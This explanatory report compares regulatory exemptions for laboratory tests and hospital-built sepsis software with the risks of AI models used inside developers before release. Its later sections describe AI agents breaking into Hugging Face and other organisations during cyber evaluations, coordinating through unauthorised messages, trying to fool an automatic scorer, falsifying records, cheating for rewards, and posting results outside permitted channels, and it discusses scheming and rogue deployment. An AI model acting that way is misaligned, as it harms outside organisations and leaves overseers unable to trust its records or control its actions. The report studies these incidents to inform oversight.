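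None of the criteria depends on whether anyone sells the software, so a hospital and a company with identical programs get the same result, unlike under the EU's in-house exemption.

The sepsis model could have trouble with the first and fourth criteria. It may read a stream of repeated vital signs, and if these count as a pattern, it fails the first. The fourth is a problem for any deep-learning model, because doctors have little to review when even the developers can't fully trace how the model combines dozens of measurements into a score. Doctors in a busy emergency department also have little time to review it. Duke's team arranged for Sepsis Watch to count as decision support, but that was before the FDA's 2022 guidance, which lists software that alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device.

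Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions that the statute did not contain. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 version, which replaces it, as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the new document doesn't specifically mention AI, and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (Abram) describes a more deregulatory approach that includes enforcement discretion, which is also how the exemption for laboratory tests began. Since the four criteria are in the statute, a later FDA could read them more strictly again.

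If the model fails the criteria, it is a device, but the hospital still may not have a manufacturer's duties. A person must notify the FDA in advance if they are required to register with the agency and are about to put a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution". A hospital that doesn't give its software to anyone else can argue that it isn't distributing it. The statute also excuses licensed practitioners from registering if they make devices solely for their own practice. This exemption plainly covers a doctor who writes a small program for her own clinic, but it is less clear that it covers a hospital corporation with thousands of employees.

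In 2000 the FDA announced that it would treat hospitals as manufacturers if they cleaned and reused single-use devices such as catheters, even if they reused them only on their own patients. By the same reasoning, a hospital that writes software to help decide who gets antibiotics could plausibly count as a manufacturer too. No court seems to have decided whether it does.

After the Texas judgment, hospitals have a new argument: a risk score is simply part of the care they give. Bradley and colleagues expect the judgment to encourage challenges to other cases in which the FDA regulates "services" as devices. But a hospital's case would be weaker than the laboratories' in one respect. Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device in 2016, which implied that other software functions are devices, and it had written nothing comparable about laboratories' tests.

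For now, a hospital that builds a sepsis model will probably not face premarket review, but it can't be sure whether the reason is the Cures Act, the wording on commercial distribution or the FDA's priorities. It can ask the FDA, as Duke did, but it has good reason not to if it expects an unwelcome answer.

### Did waiting make regulation harder?

The history of LDTs suggests that an exemption becomes harder to withdraw the longer it lasts. By 2024 patients and doctors depended on tests that no regulator had reviewed. The FDA feared that full enforcement would take some good tests away from them, so it left existing tests on the market. Laboratories had built national businesses on the assumption that their tests would not need premarket review, which gave them a reason to fight the change and the money to do it. They could also point to decades of FDA inaction as a sign that the law had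 never applied to them.

A simpler explanation, based on the Texas court's reasoning, is that Congress never gave the FDA the power to regulate laboratory tests. On this view, the definition of a device meant the same thing in 1976 as in 2025, and an FDA rule on these tests would have been just as unlawful in 1977, so the agency did not weaken its case by waiting.

The simpler explanation may well be right about the statute, but it doesn't account for everything that happened. The court's argument relies on CLIA, which Congress passed in 1988, twelve years after the device amendments. The FDA had left laboratories' tests alone during those years. If it had been reviewing them since 1977, Congress would probably have said in 1988 how the two systems fit together. Courts would also have considered an earlier rule while they still deferred to agencies, and it might have survived.

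Blood donor screening is a rough comparison because the FDA never relaxed the rules there, and the agency reports that blood establishments have generally complied. This fits the idea that laboratories resist review mainly when they are used to working without it. But separate regulations expressly require authorised tests for donor screening, and that clearer legal basis could equally explain the compliance.

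Congress could have removed the legal doubt about the FDA's authority by passing the VALID Act, but the bill failed. Its opponents included laboratories and academic medical centres with thousands of tests in use, a constituency that barely existed in 1976. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since a gap in the statute can explain why the FDA lost in court, and decades of unregulated growth help explain why Congress hadn't closed the gap. Clear authority from the start would have protected the FDA in court, but the agency could still have left that authority unused until too many people depended on the exemption.

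## What does the evidence say about the safety of exempt medical tools?

Nobody seems to know how often laboratory-developed tests harm patients. When members of the House asked FDA officials for evidence of harm at a 2015 hearing, the officials could not give a rate. Researchers and regulators have instead collected cases, sent identical samples to many laboratories and counted the problems that reviewers find in applications. There is even less evidence on software that hospitals build themselves, and it consists mostly of surveys, one small inspection campaign and a few hospitals' accounts of their own tools.

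### Twenty cases and a rebuttal

On 16 November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of LDTs that it believed had harmed or might have harmed patients. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, noted that the report came out just before a House hearing and suggested that questions at an earlier House hearing may have influenced the timing.

A month later, the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional body that went on to sue the FDA over its 2024 rule, answered the agency case by case in *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015). It concluded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from only a few of the 20 tests. It blamed most of the other problems on doctors who misused results or on laboratory errors that CLIA inspectors should catch, and it called some of the alleged harms speculative.

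Some of these objections are strong. Ovacheck, a blood test for ovarian cancer, never went on sale in the United States because other scientists reanalysed the underlying data and found serious flaws. A Duke University test for choosing chemotherapy never got beyond clinical trials, and its main problem was falsified research data. In a case about autism, clinics gave children hyperbaric oxygen and drugs that remove metals from the body, treatments that would have been wrong whatever the test showed.

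The association does accept that OvaSure, another ovarian cancer test, "lacks validity". It doesn't defend the science behind a fibromyalgia test, or behind a genetic test meant to predict heart disease and the response to statins. It argues instead that the modernised CLIA programme it had proposed, with outside medical experts, would have assessed these tests properly. But CLIA as it stood left clinical validity unchecked. On these tests, the two sides disagree mainly about which agency should have stopped them.

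The argument over a Lyme disease test shows why it is hard to calculate an error rate from a set of cases. The FDA had described eight false positives, and laboratories had run the test 50,000 to 70,000 times. The association divided the false positives by the number of tests and concluded that only 0.016% of results were falsely positive. However, the eight were only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. A patient with a false positive may take the antibiotics and never learn of the mistake. The association's rate, about one in 6,000, is also hard to reconcile with its statement in the same passage that Lyme tests commonly give false positives, whether or not the FDA has cleared them, because their designers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a case.

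The association also pointed to harm that regulation could cause. Its best example is prenatal screening, which tests the mother's blood for signs of fetal chromosome disorders. The FDA worried about false results, while the association cited an economic analysis in which the new screening reduced invasive follow-up procedures by 60% and the loss of healthy fetuses from those procedures by 73.5%. If premarket review had delayed the tests by several years, some of those losses would presumably have continued. The FDA did not weigh this kind of harm in its case studies.

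The FDA assembled a larger file of concerns for its 2024 rule. Four dated from 2008 to 2011, 10 from 2012 to 2015, 15 from 2016 to 2019 and 23 from 2020 to 2023. This increase, which the agency called a growing body of evidence, doesn't show that tests were getting worse, because the number of tests was also growing and the pandemic led many laboratories to submit applications to the FDA for the first time.

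### The same samples in many laboratories

A more systematic approach is *proficiency testing*, in which an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with the correct ones. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2017) used results from a College of American Pathologists programme for three genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Mutations in these genes help doctors choose cancer drugs. For each gene, some laboratories used their own tests and others used FDA-approved companion diagnostics, which identify the patients a particular drug is likely to help.

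*Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* covers 6,897 responses, including 2,524 for BRAF on 14 samples and 2,216 for EGFR on 11. It found that laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) and FDA-approved assays were both highly accurate and performed about equally well. It also found that most laboratories with an approved kit had changed how they used it, for example to serve a wider range of patients or samples. The paper treats this as turning the kit into an LDT.

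The second finding weakens the first because, as the FDA pointed out, if most of the "approved" tests were in fact modified, the study mainly compared LDTs with other LDTs. The FDA also objected to using proficiency testing in this way because laboratories know that they are being tested, the samples are usually easier to test than real tumour tissue, and the exercise covers only part of the procedure. Proficiency testing also does not measure clinical validity. The three genes in this study were already well-established guides to treatment, so the study could not have detected the kind of problem that OvaSure had.

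Averages can also hide a bad laboratory. Suppose nine laboratories get every sample right and a tenth gets a third of its samples wrong. Their average accuracy is about 97%, but a patient whose sample goes to the tenth has a one-in-three chance of a wrong result.

The FDA preferred a pilot study by Pfeifer and colleagues, which compared laboratories one by one with an approved companion diagnostic. Nineteen laboratories used their own tests on physical samples made to resemble preserved tumour tissue, and analysed computer files of genetic data, called "dry" samples. The approved test found every variant. Seven of the 19 laboratories reported every variant correctly, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more.

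Zehir and colleagues later reanalysed the results using the methods of the College's proficiency programme and judged the laboratories' performance excellent. According to the FDA, their figures still showed only eight laboratories reporting everything correctly and four making more than five errors. The reanalysis makes the typical laboratory look better, but the spread between laboratories remains, and that is what matters to a patient who doesn't choose where the sample goes. Nineteen laboratories and one type of cancer test are still a narrow basis for judging tens of thousands of tests.

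The FDA withdrew one of its comparisons. It had cited a study that found large differences among tests for tumour mutational burden, a count of mutations used to select patients for immunotherapy. A commenter objected that two FDA-authorised tests in the study had also varied, and the agency agreed that the study did not show that laboratories' tests were worse.

European studies have found both good and mediocre performance. *Performance and Cost Efficiency of KRAS Mutation Testing for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* reports 5,448 results from 120 DNA samples sent to 40 French laboratories. The laboratories agreed closely even though they used different methods, some of them developed in-house, and only one of 1,128 results from tumour tissue was a false positive. In *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma*, 88 centres each received ten tumour specimens,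 and 32 centres failed the first round. Nine of those had only missed the deadline, but 23 had reported at least one false positive or false negative. On a second attempt, 23 of the 32 passed.

The Italian researchers compared laboratory techniques, not in-house tests with commercial ones, so the failure rate they found can't be attributed to in-house tests. Their second round is more informative here because most centres that had been making mistakes did better after learning of them, without anyone having reviewed their tests in advance.

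Tests also differ in which mutations they can detect, and an accuracy score on a fixed set of mutations doesn't measure this. Benayed and colleagues studied lung cancer patients at a centre that used an FDA-authorised DNA test and then an in-house RNA test, which could detect gene fusions that the authorised test was not designed to find. The RNA test found such changes in 33 patients, ten of whom received a matching drug. The researchers reported that 80% of the ten benefited. The FDA recalculated the figure as 6% by dividing by all 33 patients and excluding from the count of those who benefited anyone whose cancer had only stopped growing. It added that authorised tests could have identified the two patients it still counted as benefiting. The FDA's stricter definition of benefit is defensible, but dividing by all 33 patients makes the test look worse than it was, because patients who never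 received the drug could not have benefited from it.

### What reviewers in New York found

New York State has reviewed laboratories' own tests since 1991 and had received more than 15,000 applications by March 2020, including requests to modify tests it had already approved. Its reviewers therefore see a much larger share of the market than anyone who collects cases. According to the New York State Department of Health's *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data*, a committee first sorts tests by risk. Laboratories may offer low-risk tests without a technical review, moderate-risk tests while the review is under way, and high-risk tests only after full approval.

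The department approved 46% of applications without asking for anything further. It sent one request for more documents or clarification in 33% of cases, two in 14%, three in 5% and more than three in 2%. The state told the FDA that it could not approve more than half of the original applications, because of "design flaws, inadequate validation data, and process problems". It described one test with an error that would have endangered patients.

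Gibbs and Mullen (2024), two lawyers critical of the FDA's rule, interpreted the same numbers very differently in *The End, of a Long and Winding Road*. They pointed out that the FDA also requests more information in the first round for between 63% and 78% of ordinary commercial applications under 510(k), the usual American route for moderate-risk devices. They argued that, by the FDA's reasoning, the whole device industry would be in a terrible state. They thought the better measure was how many tests eventually won approval.

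Their comparison is a good reason not to treat 54% as a defect rate, since some requests will have concerned a dangerous design and others a missing page. Eventual approval is also a poor measure of the original tests, because a laboratory may have fixed a serious fault before approval. The most useful figure would be the share of applications in which reviewers found an error that could have changed a patient's result, but New York's summary doesn't include it.

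The state's figures also don't come from a typical group of laboratories. Every applicant knew that a reviewer would look at its data, which probably made some prepare more carefully and may have kept the weakest from applying. Laboratories outside the state submitted 77% of the 2,665 applications from 2018 to 2020. They could sell the same test in most other states without waiting for New York's decision, so patients elsewhere may have received results from tests that New York had sent back for correction.

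During the pandemic, the FDA also saw the work of laboratories it did not normally review, because the exemption did not cover tests for a declared emergency. The FDA concluded from its conversations with them that many did not know how to validate a test properly. One academic medical centre disputed this, saying that laboratories had deliberately submitted minimal data to get quick feedback and that nobody would normally consider such data sufficient. Laboratories were also short of chemicals and under pressure to expand very quickly, so their work in 2020 is a poor guide to what they do in an ordinary year.

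### Theranos

The Californian company Theranos is the best-known example of a laboratory that sold unreliable results from its own technology. It claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and from 2013 it sold results to the public through Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona. Theranos built its analyser, the Edison, and used it only in its own laboratory. A company that sold such machines to hospitals would first have needed the FDA's permission. Theranos treated its tests as LDTs and began selling most of them without that permission.

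The Edison ran only about a dozen kinds of test. Theranos ran many of the others on commercial analysers, some of which it had altered to work with very small samples. Customers could not tell which machine had produced their result.

FDA inspectors visited Theranos in August and September 2015. Their main finding was that the company was shipping the small tube that held finger-prick blood between states without clearance. The exemption did not cover the tube, because the FDA does not count collection devices used outside a laboratory as part of an LDT. The inspectors also criticised how the company handled complaints and documented its designs. They published no findings on whether the Edison gave accurate results.

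The CLIA inspectors looked at the testing itself, starting at Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in September 2015. In January 2016, CMS told the company that problems there posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". One of the tests concerned measures clotting, and doctors use it to set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A wrong result can lead to a dangerous bleed or a stroke. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results. In July 2016, CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years.

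CLIA therefore gave regulators enough power to stop Theranos, but they used it only after about two years of sales. An earlier inspector had visited in December 2013, but according to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, the company did not show the inspector the room where it kept the Edisons.

The warnings about Theranos came largely from people who had worked there. In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a junior employee, wrote under a false name to New York's laboratory regulators about how the company handled proficiency testing. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, complained to CMS in September 2015, a few days before the inspectors arrived. Carreyrou, then at the *Wall Street Journal*, spoke to former employees and published his first article that October.

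The exemption allowed Theranos to sell results from a machine that no regulator had examined, without having to publish data on accuracy or report faulty tests to the FDA. It did not allow the company to report results when its laboratory's quality checks were failing, which CLIA forbids, or to mislead investors. In 2022 one jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, of defrauding both investors and patients.

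Premarket review would probably have delayed the Edison, because reviewers would have asked how its results compared with those of an established method. It might not have exposed the fraud, since a company willing to deceive its investors might also have given the FDA selected data. Theranos obtained FDA clearance for one herpes virus test in July 2015, while the rest of its business was in serious trouble.

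The case of one dishonest company also cannot show how accurate honest laboratories' tests are. It is better evidence about how problems are detected. Patients and their doctors saw individual results, some of which looked odd, but they could not see the failed quality checks that would have explained the odd ones.

### Software that hospitals build

Studies of hospital software mostly examine whether hospitals check their tools and rarely examine what happens to patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most often models supplied with their electronic patient records. Of the hospitals that used models, roughly half had built at least one themselves, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had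 checked for bias.

Hospitals that built models were more likely to run these local checks. This is mildly reassuring about in-house tools, though it may only mean that hospitals with data scientists do both. The survey recorded whether hospitals said they had evaluated their models but not the results, so it doesn't show how well the models performed.

*Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023) describes visits by Belgium's medicines and devices agency, the AFMPS, to eight randomly selected hospitals in Flanders, Brussels and Wallonia, where officials talked to the people in charge of software. Three of the eight wrote their own software, mostly for administration, billing and internal communication. Only one had built something that counted as a medical device, a module in the electronic patient record that combined stored data with current vital signs to assign each intensive care patient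 to a risk class, much like the sepsis model in the earlier examples.

The agency found that hospitals generally knew little or nothing about the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR, which had by then applied for two and a half years. It also found that they had little expertise in deciding whether a program was a medical device. A hospital that does not realise its software is a device has no reason to write the file, publish the declaration or notify the agency as Belgian law requires.

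Eight hospitals are too few to estimate how common such tools are. One in eight is statistically compatible with anything from under 1% of Belgian hospitals to about half. The agency also spoke to software managers, who may not know about a calculator that a doctor built in a spreadsheet. It asked about legal compliance, and a hospital can have a good model without the paperwork, so the findings don't show whether the intensive care module worked. Several hospitals told the agency they wanted to build software in future, and the agency plans to add the subject to its regular inspections.

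Duke's Sepsis Watch shows how carefully a hospital can proceed without a regulator's premarket review. During the silent period described earlier, before any nurse or doctor acted on the model's predictions, the team could compare them with what happened to patients. A fault in the live data feed would have shown up then without affecting anyone's care. After the launch, a score had to go through both a nurse and a physician before it could affect treatment. The team then published an account of its work so that outsiders could criticise it.

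That account describes how Duke introduced the tool, but it isn't a trial of whether patients did better. The stronger results come from San Diego, where the COMPOSER team reported fewer deaths than projected, though with the weaknesses already noted. Both sites are large academic centres whose staff have the time and motive to publish. A small hospital whose model failed would be much less likely to write a paper about it, so the published cases probably show in-house software at its best.

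Commercial software can also escape review. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, provided hundreds of hospitals with a sepsis model that the FDA had not reviewed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital.

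### Why the harm rate is unknown

To work out a harm rate, someone would need to know how many patients exempt tools have been used on, how many of those patients came to harm, and how many would have come to harm anyway.

The number of exempt tools is unknown because neither the United States nor the EU keeps a full list. The FDA asked CMS and the College of American Pathologists about tests that laboratories develop themselves, but neither collected this information for all such tests. American hospitals do not have to list the models they build, and the Belgian visits suggest that some European hospitals don't know they should publish a declaration.

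The number of injuries is also hard to find, because exempt tools are largely not covered by the incident reporting rules that device companies must follow. Some commenters on the FDA's rule argued that if these tests were dangerous, patients would have sued, and they cited a newspaper article that had found no reported lawsuit over an LDT result. The FDA replied that there had been lawsuits, but it described the ones it cited as being about misleading claims for tests, and some of the plaintiffs were shareholders or investors. Neither side's evidence does much to establish whether the tests are dangerous. A patient can sue over a wrong result only after discovering that it was wrong, and few patients have reason to know whether a laboratory or a company designed the test.

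The hardest problem is that harm from a tool's error usually looks like harm from the disease. If a sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the record will show a death from sepsis, which kills many patients even when doctors recognise it early. If a cancer test misses a mutation, the patient gets a less suitable drug and the tumour grows, which is common in cancer anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much a single hospital could miss. Suppose it treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and normally loses 100 of them, and a faulty update to its model causes ten more deaths in a year. Chance alone moves the annual total up or down by about ten, so 110 deaths would look like an ordinary bad year. If 100 such hospitals used the same commercial model and pooled their figures, they would normally expect about 10,000 deaths. Chance would move that total by only about 95, so an extra 1,000 deaths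 would be clearly visible.

Hospitals differ and patients change from year to year, so even the pooled signal would be less clear in practice. But the calculation shows a disadvantage of in-house tools. A fault in one hospital's model harms fewer people than a fault in a widely used product, so it is much harder to detect in the figures. Reviewing individual cases might reveal the fault sooner, if staff suspect the model and keep a record of its predictions.

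Hardly anyone has been in a position to count injuries from exempt tools, so the small number known is not good evidence that the tools are safe. Nor is there good reason to assume that many injuries have gone uncounted. The laboratories in the French study did very well with methods that included their own, and a hospital may build a tool because the commercial ones suit its patients badly. Whether an exempt tool does net harm also depends on what the hospital would otherwise have used, which might be an approved product, a worse product, or a doctor's unaided judgement. Very few of these studies measured the difference this made to patients' health.

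## What risks arise from AI models before their developers release them?

Exempt medical tools have been in use for decades, and nobody has a reliable count of the patients they have harmed. Internal deployment of AI is much newer and also lacks a reliable count of harms, but developers have begun to disclose incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the two companies.

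### How internal use differs from public use

Customers normally reach a model through an interface that limits what it can do and filters out dangerous requests. Staff may use versions without these safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" models described earlier. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept the extra risk because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and because an unrestricted model is more useful for research.

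Besides having wider access to code and training runs, an internal model may be able to call on other AI systems, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. If one model starts a second, and the second edits code that a third depends on, a mistake can spread without a person approving each step. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check, such as a periodic audit or a review of the model's output, would catch a risk that builds up this way.

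Internal models probably also change more often than released ones. A company that sells a model has to keep each version fairly stable because customers build products on it. Inside the company, staff can retrain the model and connect it to other systems whenever they like, so a safety assessment from March may not describe the model they are using in May.

Internal models also lack the outside users and researchers who watch a released product. Regulators learned about Theranos largely from people who had worked there, and an AI company's employees may likewise be the only people able to warn regulators about an internal model.

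### How much the companies use their own models

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

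In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Both findings can be true because writing code is only part of the work. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and running them takes computing power.

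OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

All these figures are self-reported, and small differences in definition can change them a lot. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the earlier claim, attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. The evidence supports the direction of the trend much better than any particular percentage.

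### Five routes to harm

Before release, a model can cause harm most directly by acting on computers that don't belong to its developer. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, may have a goal, many hours to pursue it and some way of reaching a network. If it can't finish the task as intended, it may use someone else's system to do so, even without a hostile aim. Of these scenarios, many researchers worry most about a model copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there.

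METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished company information when it assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that works on its own without people knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR did not find that the agents had started one.

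Employees could also misuse a model. Someone with the right permissions could remove its safety training and have it plan a cyberattack, or use it to pass company secrets to a foreign government. Careless instructions might do similar damage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attributed its July incidents to a malicious employee, so concern about insiders rests mainly on their access.

Someone could steal a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The nearest public case is less serious, because outsiders gained use of a model but not a copy of its weights. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that they got into Claude Mythos, a model under restricted release, with the help of a chain of breaches at third-party suppliers. If outsiders can reach a restricted model through a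 supplier, a purely internal one may not be much safer.

Automated AI research adds a slower route, because a flaw in one model can survive in the next. Suppose an internal model writes the program that scores its successor's answers during training, and the program wrongly favours answers that sound confident. Training will then make the successor overconfident, while staff see only rising scores. Stix and colleagues are more concerned about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They warn that a scheming model could go undetected while its research work gave it increasing access and resources. Transformer points out that a model could also distort experiments in small ways, which would be hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

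Using AI for research can also remove faults. Anthropic found that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. However, if people can no longer keep up with the volume of code, the model that reviews it will often be the same one that wrote it, or a closely related one, and may miss the same faults.

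Power could become concentrated even if every model worked as intended. A company whose models speed up its research gets better models, which speed up the research further, and its competitors fall behind. Stix and colleagues think such a company might keep its best models for itself, so that outsiders would not see its lead growing. They fear that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. This risk has the least direct evidence behind it, and Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling, which suggests that the feedback there is still fairly weak.

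### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
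|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual activity by agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
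| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face therefore discovered and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was involved. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

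Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI first called the prototype "pre-release" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), but the August report states that the company never intended to release it. A rule that takes effect at release would therefore never have applied to the prototype, though it would eventually have applied to a pre-release model.

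METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

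The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused a customer's account at another, unnamed service and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Such changes could have spread the harm to everyone who downloaded them.

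Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from this group. The company had trained the prototype to be persistent, so it rarely gave up. OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were using Hugging Face to try to get a passing score.

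Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but METR found that agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but METR's finding is still awkward for oversight because outsiders mostly depend on the company's own logs.

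The prototype had learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and that it probed systems outside the task more often as one training run progressed. Part of its training took place while other agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages. This is a mild example of a model acquiring a fault in training, although no AI researcher had designed that training.

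OpenAI later ran an experiment with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. These could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the evaluation by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the product customers use, but an assessor who examined only the public version would have learned little about the danger of the internal one.

### Other disclosures in July

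On 20 July, the day before announcing its role in the intrusion, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on and posted the results to GitHub, a website for sharing code, despite restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside systems.

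OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method. Several later record-setting entries credited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but OpenAI could not take the information back. That would have mattered much more if the model had posted a dangerous discovery or private data.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks. Transformer noted that the public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened.

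OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

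In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real, but it carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

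Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations the same day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That reasonably explains how they got onto the internet, but it fits the Opus 4.7 case less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real.

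Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some rare failures. Anthropic found these only because another company's announcement prompted it to look, so there have probably been more incidents than the public knows about.

### Testing and working use

All the break-ins above happened in testing. Laws may exempt research and testing but cover a model that staff use for their work.

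The problems disclosed from actual use have been milder. When OpenAI replayed some of the long-running model's problem sessions with the new safeguards, the monitor missed a few unwanted actions, which OpenAI judged low severity. In one, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

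Using a model for ordinary work is probably less likely to lead to a break-in than running a cyber evaluation, which asks the model to attack something and often removes the safeguards that would stop it. But a model that helps staff may have access to the company's real code and credentials, which an isolated test is supposed to withhold. The incident record therefore isn't enough to determine how dangerous ordinary use is.

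The GitHub case also shows that evaluating a model can overlap with using it. The incident happened during an evaluation, but the model produced a real research result that other people later used.

### How serious are the risks?

Developers have good reasons to test unreleased models thoroughly and without the usual safeguards. If filters block every dangerous request during a test, the developer can't find out what the model could do once someone got past them. OpenAI and Anthropic use such tests to decide what protections a public model needs, so a rule that discouraged testing could make released models less safe.

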